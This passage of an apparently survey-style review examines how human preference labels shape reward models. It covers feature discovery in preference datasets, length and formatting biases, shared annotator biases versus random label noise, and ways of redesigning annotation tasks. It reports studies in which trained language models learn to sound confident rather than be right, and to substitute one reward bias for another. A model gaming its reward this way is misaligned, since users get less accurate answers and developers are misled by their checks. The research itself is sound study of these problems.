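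The experts could open the sources in both datasets, but the data don't record whether they did. An annotator can spot a citation without a matching reference just by looking at the page, but has to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support the claim. The SciArena result is better evidence that the experts checked the sources, although they may recognise a wrong claim or an irrelevant paper from memory.

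Hou and colleagues also altered the ResearchQA reference lists, but showed them only to four AI judges. They changed publication years to future or wrong past ones, scrambled the words in titles, or swapped web addresses between references. Scrambled titles and false years lowered the judges' preference for a response by 6 to 20 percentage points, while swapped addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4. All four judges penalised wrong past years more than impossible future ones, so they probably weren't judging whether the references were valid. We don't know whether experts would do better on the same lists. Anyone who reads the references can see a scrambled title, but annotators would have to open the links to discover swapped addresses.

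## What do the finished labels reward, and what does a reward model learn from them?

Finished labels tend to reward direct answers and clear formatting, but most other preferences differ between datasets. A reward model can learn any feature that predicts the choice, even if it didn't influence the annotator. Random mistakes in the labels mostly weaken what the model learns, but biases that many annotators share become part of what it rewards.

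### Finding the features

Researchers can't tell from a single row of preference data why the annotator chose a response, but with thousands of rows they can see what the chosen responses have in common. The simplest approach is to pick a feature, such as length, and check whether it predicts the choice, but this finds only the features researchers think to test. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds the features without researchers having to specify them.

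They start with an embedding model, similar to Sentence-BERT, that turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. They then subtract one list from the other. This largely cancels out what the responses share and leaves a list that represents how they differ, though no single number in it has a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder makes the list readable. This small neural network compresses each list into a few values, then approximately rebuilds the list from them. It has 32 features but can use only about four for each pair. Each feature has its own list of 1,536 numbers, and the network rebuilds a difference by multiplying each active feature's list by that feature's value and adding the results. Training makes the rebuilt lists as close as possible to the originals. Because the network can use so few features per pair, it rebuilds the lists most accurately when each feature captures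 a difference that appears in many pairs.

A positive value means response A has more of the feature, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the feature isn't active for that pair. In the beef patty example, the active features might include asking a question instead of giving advice, and making a joke.

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs with high values and ask what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the proposed description to 300 other pairs. They keep the feature only if the second model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a name such as "uses emojis" only loosely describes its feature.

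The labels come in only at the last step. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α allows for a general preference for one side. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how often a response wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when the other response has more. A change of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other response wins about 40.5%.

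### What a dataset can measure

Without using any labels, Movva and colleagues can identify which preferences a dataset could reveal. They call these measurable preferences, and they call the ones that appear in the labels expressed preferences. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether annotators value politeness, however many people take part.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the labels depend on where the responses come from. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether they address a sensitive topic. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses at a time with instructions to reflect diverse values. Those responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend practical steps or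 a change of mindset. A developer who wanted to learn which values people prefer would learn little from a PRISM comparison in which one of the two responses was a refusal.

### What annotators rewarded

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and a Reddit dataset that uses comment upvotes as labels. The table gives some of their results, with length held constant.

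| Dataset | What the response has more of | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
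| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The annotator who chose the mayonnaise response over the teriyaki question made the slightly more common choice for HH-RLHF. A change of seven points means direct advice beats a clarifying question about 53 or 54 times in 100.

LMArena and HH-RLHF seem to contradict each other on refusals, but their labelers had different tasks. Anthropic asked its HH-RLHF annotators to identify the more harmful response, while LMArena's visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains one reward model on both harm judgments and preference votes.

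The sustainability result shows the risk of inferring annotators' values from their labels. About three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers read the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the question. Annotators may have been right to reject these responses, but a reward model could learn to penalise responses that mention sustainability even when the user asks about it.

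All these figures are correlations. The researchers fitted each feature separately, controlling only for length, so the figure for one feature can include the effects of others that tend to occur with it. If well-formatted responses are also better organised, for example, the figure for formatting reflects both. Separating the two effects would take an experiment, but a reward model can use formatting to predict people's choices whether or not it influenced them.

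The features also leave a lot unexplained, especially in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues compared them with a fine-tuned reward model using a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. Part of what they miss may be accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. The results therefore can't show how much annotators reward correct answers.

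### Do the features match annotators' own reasons?

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the features active for the same pair of responses, usually four. There was a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

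The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features describe differences people can see, but weaker evidence about why people chose as they did. A feature is active if the two responses differ on it, whether or not it predicts the label, so anyone who describes the responses accurately should match active features more often than inactive ones. The 33.3% figure also suggests that many explanations were so vague, or the matching so loose, that almost any feature could count as a match.

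### Turning labels into written principles

An earlier method asks a language model to work out the annotators' rules. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the procedure of Constitutional AI, in which a model labels responses using written principles. Their method starts from the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
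2. The method groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which response it favours, if either.
5. The method keeps the principles that agree with the labels most often, after subtracting the cases where they disagree.

To test the final list of principles, researchers check whether a model that follows it can reproduce labels it hasn't seen. On ordinary human labels, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. This result is weak evidence about the principles, because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. Reversing the same labels gave a more informative test. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them, so the method had found principles that contradicted the model's own preferences, using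 only 65 labeled pairs.

Movva and colleagues, who developed the newer method, compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles that each method found in each dataset. Of the newer method's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the older method's 50 principles. The older method missed the preference for formatting and unsafe answers in LMArena's labels, and tended to produce general principles such as answering the question directly. Each method found some predictive features that the other didn't, so a developer could reasonably use both.

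### Length and formatting

Longer and more heavily formatted answers win more votes, but length and formatting usually occur together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's website for comparing AI models. They used a Bradley–Terry formula that included both the differences in style between answers and a strength for each of 116 models. Without the model strengths, the estimated effect of bold text would include the effects of other qualities of the models that use it often.

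The apparent effect of bold text shrinks as the formula includes more features. The last column shows how often a response would win if it had one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise equal rival.

| Features in the formula | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text only | +27.0% | 56.0% |
| All formatting | +19.0% | 54.3% |
| Formatting, length and language | +11.0% | 52.6% |

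In the full formula, one standard deviation of extra length raises the odds by 8.3%. The increase is 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. This is consistent with extra words first supplying missing information and later adding padding, although the votes aren't enough to confirm this. Varied vocabulary raises the odds by 16.8%, more than bold text does. It may partly reflect specific or technical content, which a voter could reasonably reward.

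Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full formula, it raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one message and by 3.1% when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, or the users who choose to continue a conversation may already differ from those who stop in what they want or how carefully they read.

When Zilinskas and colleagues fully adjusted the ranking for style, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Across the 38 models they could match to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the ranking's correlation with the index fell from 0.72 to 0.64. If style only misled voters, removing its effect should have raised the correlation. The sample is small, and such benchmarks don't measure the same things as a conversation, but the result is a reason to doubt that style is pure bias. More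 able models may also organise their answers better.

Termignon and colleagues, who describe the same website, warn that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that a slow model may lose votes regardless of what it writes. Because speed isn't part of the text, analyzing the responses wouldn't reveal its effect.

Other evidence suggests that these effects are modest on average. *Preference learning in shades of gray (2026)* reports that chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones, but their lengths overlapped too much for length alone to distinguish them. In *Judging the Judges (2026)*, two people compared 30 pairs of texts with and without Markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and lists. They preferred the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, a sample too small to rule out an even split. Four of the five AI judges preferred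 it more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. Replacing human labels with AI labels could therefore increase the reward for formatting.

An average can also hide opposite tastes. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest formatting effect Movva and colleagues mention, yet they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every reader has to follow the majority's preference.

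### Random mistakes and shared biases

Random mistakes and shared biases can make labels look equally unreliable but have very different effects on what a reward model learns. Suppose a cautious answer is right, the other answer is wrong, and careful annotators would choose the right one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the right answer's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Now suppose 20% of the labels are reversed at random. The right answer then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the score difference falls to 0.75. Given enough labels, the right answer would still score higher at any rate of random reversal below 50%. A rate of 20% is plausible, since it would produce the repeat consistency seen in the three-day test.

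A shared taste for confident answers works differently. Suppose the wrong answer sounds confident, and this adds 2 to its score. The difference becomes 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and the right answer wins only 35% of the time. Asking more people makes this worse:

| Annotators voting on the pair | Majority is right: 20% random reversals | Majority is right: confident tone worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 35% |
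| 3 | 76% | 28% |
| 11 | 90% | 15% |

The value of 2 is only an illustration, although experiments have found that people miss more factual errors in assertive answers.

Overall accuracy might not show the difference. When the right answer is also the confident one, its two advantages add up to 3.39 and it wins 97% of the time. If confident wording falls on right and wrong answers equally often, the right answer wins about 66% of comparisons overall, almost the same as the 68% with random reversals. A developer who checked the labels against known answers would probably judge the two datasets equally good, unless they looked separately at pairs where the wrong answer sounded more confident.

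The reward models would still differ. One trained on randomly reversed labels learns a smaller reward for being right, while one trained on labels with the shared bias can learn to give 1.39 points for being right and 2 for sounding confident. A language model trained on the second model's scores gains more by sounding confident than by being right, and sounding confident is usually easier.

A shared bias follows a pattern, so a developer who knows the pattern can look for the affected labels. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on other subjects didn't change detectably. Reversing those labels replaces the voters' preferences with the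 developer's rather than correcting mistakes in the ordinary sense. But the result is experimental evidence that a fairly small group of labels had made the reward model score unsafe answers above safe ones.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate by randomly reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) reward models on each version of the data. The test pairs kept their original labels.

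Wu's main measure is the reward margin, the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. From a curve fitted to the results, Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16.3% of the labels are reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These reversals are in addition to whatever errors HH-RLHF already contains. Gemma may tolerate more reversals because it is larger, but the two models also differ in design. Developers often use much larger reward models than either.

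DeBERTa's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the chosen response higher, changed much less:

| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu argues that developers would miss this damage in ordinary checks, since few would investigate a fall of 0.9 points. The middle rows of such a table also deserve attention, because a model can change its preference on many pairs while its accuracy stays almost the same, if some changes introduce errors and others correct them.

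A reward model can still rank answers correctly when its margin is halved. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that random reversals will shrink the scores without changing their order. In the earlier example, 20% reversals cut the score difference by 46%, and the right answer stayed ahead. A smaller margin can correctly reflect less certain labels. Smaller scores do affect reinforcement learning, which usually weighs the score against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty, but a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty.

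Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the damage affects the responses a user would get. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of 1 to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Selecting with that model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and was practically zero at 50%.

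The zero is expected because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response annotators preferred. The decline at lower rates is more useful evidence, but the model trained on the original labels was one of the models being compared and also scored the comparison, which favours it over the others. The experiment shows how far the other models drift from that model, and people might not notice all of the difference. The scores from every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, also rose as it chose from more responses, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer therefore can't take rising reward scores as a sign that the responses are getting better.

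The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest, which are the close calls. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal in place, while reversing the close calls almost destroyed it. DeBERTa changed its preference on 23% of test pairs when the clear pairs were reversed and on 40% when the close calls were. This would be a problem for preference data, because annotators' choices are also least stable on close calls.

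This result is surprising because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses should do little harm. The training formula also predicts the opposite pattern. If a model gives the better response a 95% chance of being preferred, a reversed label pushes its scores with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the correct label. At 55%, the strengths are 0.55 and 0.45, so reversing the label makes much less difference to the strength of the push. Perhaps the model learned to treat the clear pairs as an exception, while the lessons from the close calls spread to other pairs. The result is hard to interpret because Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured the margins used to sort the pairs. The experiment also reversed every close call, whereas real annotators would get some of them right.

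Wu also found that reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and DeBERTa's scores rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, which makes the labels random, it was 0.15. The paper's larger figure for 50%, 0.39, is a rank correlation and isn't comparable with the 0.16. It does show that the model's rankings still correlated with length. Random labels can't contain a preference for length, so part of a reward model's length bias may come from the model or its training rather than from the annotators.

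### What current reward models reward

Reward models no longer all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. An older model barely distinguished the correct answer from the wrong one, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the wrong answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

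All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues added a caveat to some answers, saying that the writer wasn't entirely sure. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the caveat higher. When only the correct answer had the caveat, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This fits the lower win rate for uncertain responses in HH-RLHF, but the researchers didn't trace the bias back to particular labels. In ordinary text, answers that express doubt are often less reliable, so a reward model could learn to penalise doubt even from careful annotators' labels.

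Correcting one bias during training can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with one of these reward models and deducted points for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

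Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the model learning another way to earn reward once longer answers no longer raise it. Shorter answers also have less room for caveats and for working through a problem, so some of the change might occur with any reward model. Either way, a developer who checked only response length would think the correction had worked. The researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

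## Which changes to the task bring labels closer to the evaluated property?

The best-supported changes are asking annotators about one property at a time and showing them evidence for factual claims, but each has improved results by only a few percentage points. To tell whether a change brings labels closer to the evaluated property, researchers need to check the labels against something like known correct answers. Many studies instead measure how often annotators agree with each other or with older labels, and this agreement can rise while annotators keep making the same mistakes.

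### One question or several

Someone who gives an overall preference has to weigh different qualities against each other. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference. Inspectors checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

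Asking about helpfulness and safety separately works better partly because people no longer have to weigh one against the other, which is the hardest step. Two people can agree that response A is more helpful and response B is safer, yet disagree about which is better. With separate labels, the developer decides how much each property counts during training. The disagreement about priorities remains, but the developer can see it. Separate questions require a second judgement for every pair, and they don't rule out halo effects or the influence of a confident tone.

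How separate judgements are combined also matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that AI judges matched people less well when their separate judgements were combined by Pareto dominance. Under this rule, a response wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

Rubrics go further than naming the property by listing what a good response should do. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators judged 100 pairs and were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model. A poor rubric can therefore bring experienced evaluators' accuracy close to chance. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without a rubric. Writing a good rubric for every prompt could also take longer than judging the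 pair.

Some developers use general instructions for each type of task instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) told annotators to check whether code had enough comments, and to mark down answers in the wrong language. Hou and colleagues suggest rubrics for judging citations, but haven't tested them.

### Marking passages and naming features

Annotators can also mark the passages they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators do this for pairs of long answers about documents such as news articles and Yelp reviews. The annotators ticked reasons for each marked passage and then picked the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than a plain comparison. Reading the two answers probably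 takes most of the time either way.

The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that they hadn't asked annotators to mark every good and bad passage, so an annotator might agree with a mark that only someone else had made. The marks show what one reader noticed, so a developer can't assume that the unmarked text is free of errors.

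The language model rewrote its own answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version and the one before it became a training pair. People preferred the model trained on these pairs to one trained on ordinary comparisons. The difference in ratings corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 50% to 81%.

The experiment doesn't show how much the annotators' marks contributed to this result, because it didn't include a model trained on rewrites made without the marks. The language model might have improved its answers without human help. The study also didn't test whether marking passages leads people to choose the better answer more often.

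A related idea is to ask people which features mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with 36 people who chose between pictured mushrooms. The researchers gave them rules for how much each of six features, such as colour and smell, was worth. One group only chose between mushrooms, and a second also compared them on every feature. A third did both and described the important features in words.

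One method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to their choice. If someone says they chose one of two mushrooms for its colour, the method swaps the mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label. The reward model learned more accurate scores from fewer comparisons this way, especially when few features mattered.

People who compared every feature took significantly longer than people who only made choices. The group that also wrote descriptions did not, although it had the most to do. With only 12 people per group, these differences are weak evidence about how much time each version of the task takes.

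The mushroom task also avoids the main difficulty with stated reasons, because participants knew the rules they were applying. If an annotator chose an answer for its length but said they chose it for its accuracy, the method would train the reward model to ignore length. A developer might welcome this, but the added labels would reflect the annotator's stated standard rather than their actual choice. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping features is harder with text. For example, exchanging the tone of two answers requires rewriting them.

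### Ties, doubt and strength of preference

When annotators have to pick a winner, some will guess. A tie option avoids this, but annotators vary in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who chose more ties agreed less with the consensus. The study suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But frequent ties also leave less information about an annotator's ranking, which could lower agreement with the consensus even if every tie was honest.

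A tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are useless, and an ordinary row of preference data can't record which. *ResearchQA* (2025) therefore let experts answer "both bad" as well as "tie".

Annotators may also be unable to judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people checking facts the option "Can't confidently assess". But they asked people to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer, so their results provide little evidence about whether letting people admit doubt improves the remaining labels.

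Recording strength of preference is useful because strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgements per pair and used the three closest together. It excluded a pair from reward model training if even these were more than two points apart on the preference scale, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. This rule removes pairs with open disagreement but keeps pairs on which everyone missed the same error. Like filtering out inconsistent annotators, it may also remove real differences in values.

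### Changing the page

Comparing long answers is hard partly because related points appear in different places. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a page that shows each answer split into short claims by a language model. Claims that seem less relevant to the question appear in paler text, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the original text.

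In a test with 160 people, each person judged five HH-RLHF pairs on the new page and five on an ordinary one. Their choices matched the original labels 66.3% of the time on the new page and 61.6% on the ordinary one. Among people who weren't fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer on the new page.

Shi and colleagues define "accuracy" as agreement with the original labels, each of which came from one earlier annotator. The new page might have helped people find the more helpful answer or made them judge more like that annotator. The study also used only ten pairs, so a few of them could account for much of the gain.

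They also tested the page without some of its features. Thirty-six people each made three comparisons with every version, for 108 per version. The full page scored 66.7%, the page without connecting lines 65.7%, and the page without paler text 63%. These differences of one and four answers are far too small to show that either feature helps.

The language model's choice of what to fade could introduce another bias. If it fades a minor detail that is false, annotators are less likely to notice the error. One participant also warned that reading claims separately can make people lose the overall impression. Shi and colleagues accept that the page is poorly suited to judging tone or coherence.

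A new layout can also lower agreement between annotators, at least at first. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators a page that highlighted every occurrence of a word they selected, in both the article and its summaries. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Kappa corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does.

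The researchers had also changed the task from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as annotators liked. The annotators had also used the old page for six months. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of highlighting. All six annotators said the feature was useful, although one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees felt they should praise the tool, so it is worth checking usage records as well as opinions.

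Asking annotators a question about an answer's last paragraph could discourage them from stopping early. Harder comprehension questions make people reread more often, but that evidence comes from ordinary reading, not preference labeling. To test this on preference labels, a developer could put an error that should decide the comparison near the end of some answers, then check whether annotators who expect such a question catch it more often than those who don't. Repeating the same items wouldn't show whether annotators miss the ending.

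### Extra work and pay

Even a little extra work can change people's answers if only one answer requires it. *Bias in the Loop* tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and marked each suggested figure as correct or incorrect.

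The experiment varied three things independently:

- **Extra work:** half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. People who had to enter the right figure marked fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors.

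This matters for preference labels because many annotation pages require more information after some answers than after others. If annotators have to explain only strong preferences, they may report fewer of them. A developer could ask for an explanation after every answer or, as the researchers suggest, have different people do the follow-up work.

The errors people missed suggest that the bonus made no clear difference because people lacked knowledge that more money couldn't give them in a short task. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Alternatively, the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

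The total time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy, but in the fuller analysis slower people were more accurate and missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures. Because participants chose their own pace, the study doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave everyone more time.

### Help with checking

AI tools can do some of the checking that annotators skip, but annotators may copy the tools' mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* can't show whether AI suggestions help overall, because every participant received them. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, included a group that worked without AI help. Their participants judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgements with labels from high-quality raters.

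The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time. People did better than the AI on these, so the researchers used them to test which kinds of help were most useful.

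| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change | More accurate |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear change |
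| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Of the nine kinds of help tested, only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With that many tests, one such result (p = 0.023) could be due to chance.

A follow-up round with the same kind of help seemed to confirm the benefit. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3% with the quotations and 89.3% without them. But the 89.3% came from an earlier round, and many people in the follow-up could have gained practice in between. Practice makes a large difference in this task, since people working alone judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly in a still later round, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer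 helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found that explanations focused on evidence didn't make people rely too much on wrong AI advice, but it warns that selective quotation could still be very persuasive. An annotator who sees only passages that support a claim may never look for one that contradicts it.

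Written critiques are another form of help. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an AI that points out flaws in answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

None of this directly measures preference labels, since judging one sentence is simpler than choosing between two long answers. But developers already use similar aids for preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a page that shows annotators reference notes and asks them to score each response for factual support, safety and format before choosing. Hou and colleagues suggest showing the relevant passage from each cited source, but haven't tested this.

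### Training on gaze and written reasons

Developers can also give the reward model more information without changing the annotator's task. Recorded gaze and mouse movements improved predictions of IFLLM workers' choices by about five percentage points. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic gaze instead. Its method, GazeReward, gives the reward model predicted reading measures along with the text.

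Adding gaze data to a reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct raised accuracy, in the best versions, from 65.9% to 70.2% on OpenAssistant data (about 18 more correct predictions out of 416 pairs) and from 54.7% to 62.3% on HelpSteer2 (about 28 more out of 364). All six versions with gaze data beat the same model without it on both datasets, so choosing the best one doesn't explain the whole gain.

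The gain is still hard to attribute to human attention. Synthetic gaze is the same for every annotator, and it comes from text the reward model already reads. On another test, RewardBench, the models without gaze scored only 41% to 51%, where guessing would give about 50%. Synthetic gaze may give such weak models a useful summary of how difficult the text is, or the added network layers may help. Feeding in word lengths or shuffled gaze values would help separate these explanations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues haven't yet used the improved reward models to train a chatbot.

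Written reasons contain information that the responses don't. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the length limit". They trained reward models that list reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model checked how many of the annotators' points appeared in each list. A reward model received training reward only if its verdict matched the label, and received more if its reasons matched the annotators' and the matching reasons came near the top of the list.

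A developer who compares only verdicts would score two models equally even if only one of them identified the reasons behind the annotators' preference. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters. Annotators preferred response B, partly because response A was too long and left out the product's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3 identified these problems with A, while o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking the advertisements' length.

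Training on verdicts alone made the reward models' reasons diverge from the annotators' reasons. Training on the annotators' written reasons as well raised the share of the annotators' points that appeared in the models' reasons from 25% to 37%. Models trained this way also beat those trained only on verdicts by three percentage points on RM-Bench and seven on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench result is good evidence of a real improvement because the benchmark uses questions with objectively correct answers.

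Annotators' explanations may not give the true causes of their choices, but this matters less when a developer can check them against the response. For example, a developer can check whether a response exceeds 100 characters, whatever made the annotator reject it, but can't check a vague reason such as "flows better" in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that organising reasons into separate points adds little work for annotators who already write them, but most preference datasets don't include reasons.

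### Does better prediction mean better labels?

A reward model can get better at predicting labels while getting worse at measuring the evaluated property. Suppose annotators who share the preference for confident answers described earlier judge which answer is more accurate in each of 100 pairs, and the wrong answer sounds more confident in half of them.

| Pairs | Annotators choose the correct answer | Annotators choose the confident answer |
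|---|---|---|
| 50 where the correct answer sounds confident | 48 | 48 |
| 50 where the wrong answer sounds confident | 18 | 32 |
| All 100 | 66 | 80 |

A reward model that always favours the correct answer would match 66 of the 100 labels. One that always favours the confident answer would match 80, although it would be right only half the time. If a developer added process data and the reward model's agreement with these labels rose from 66% to 80%, the model might just have learned the annotators' bias more thoroughly.

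GazeReward's results and the gains from recorded mouse and gaze data have the same problem, since both measure how well a model predicts existing choices. These methods don't change the labels, so they can't make the labels more valid. They could still help a developer find labels to recheck, for example when an annotator never reached the last paragraph.

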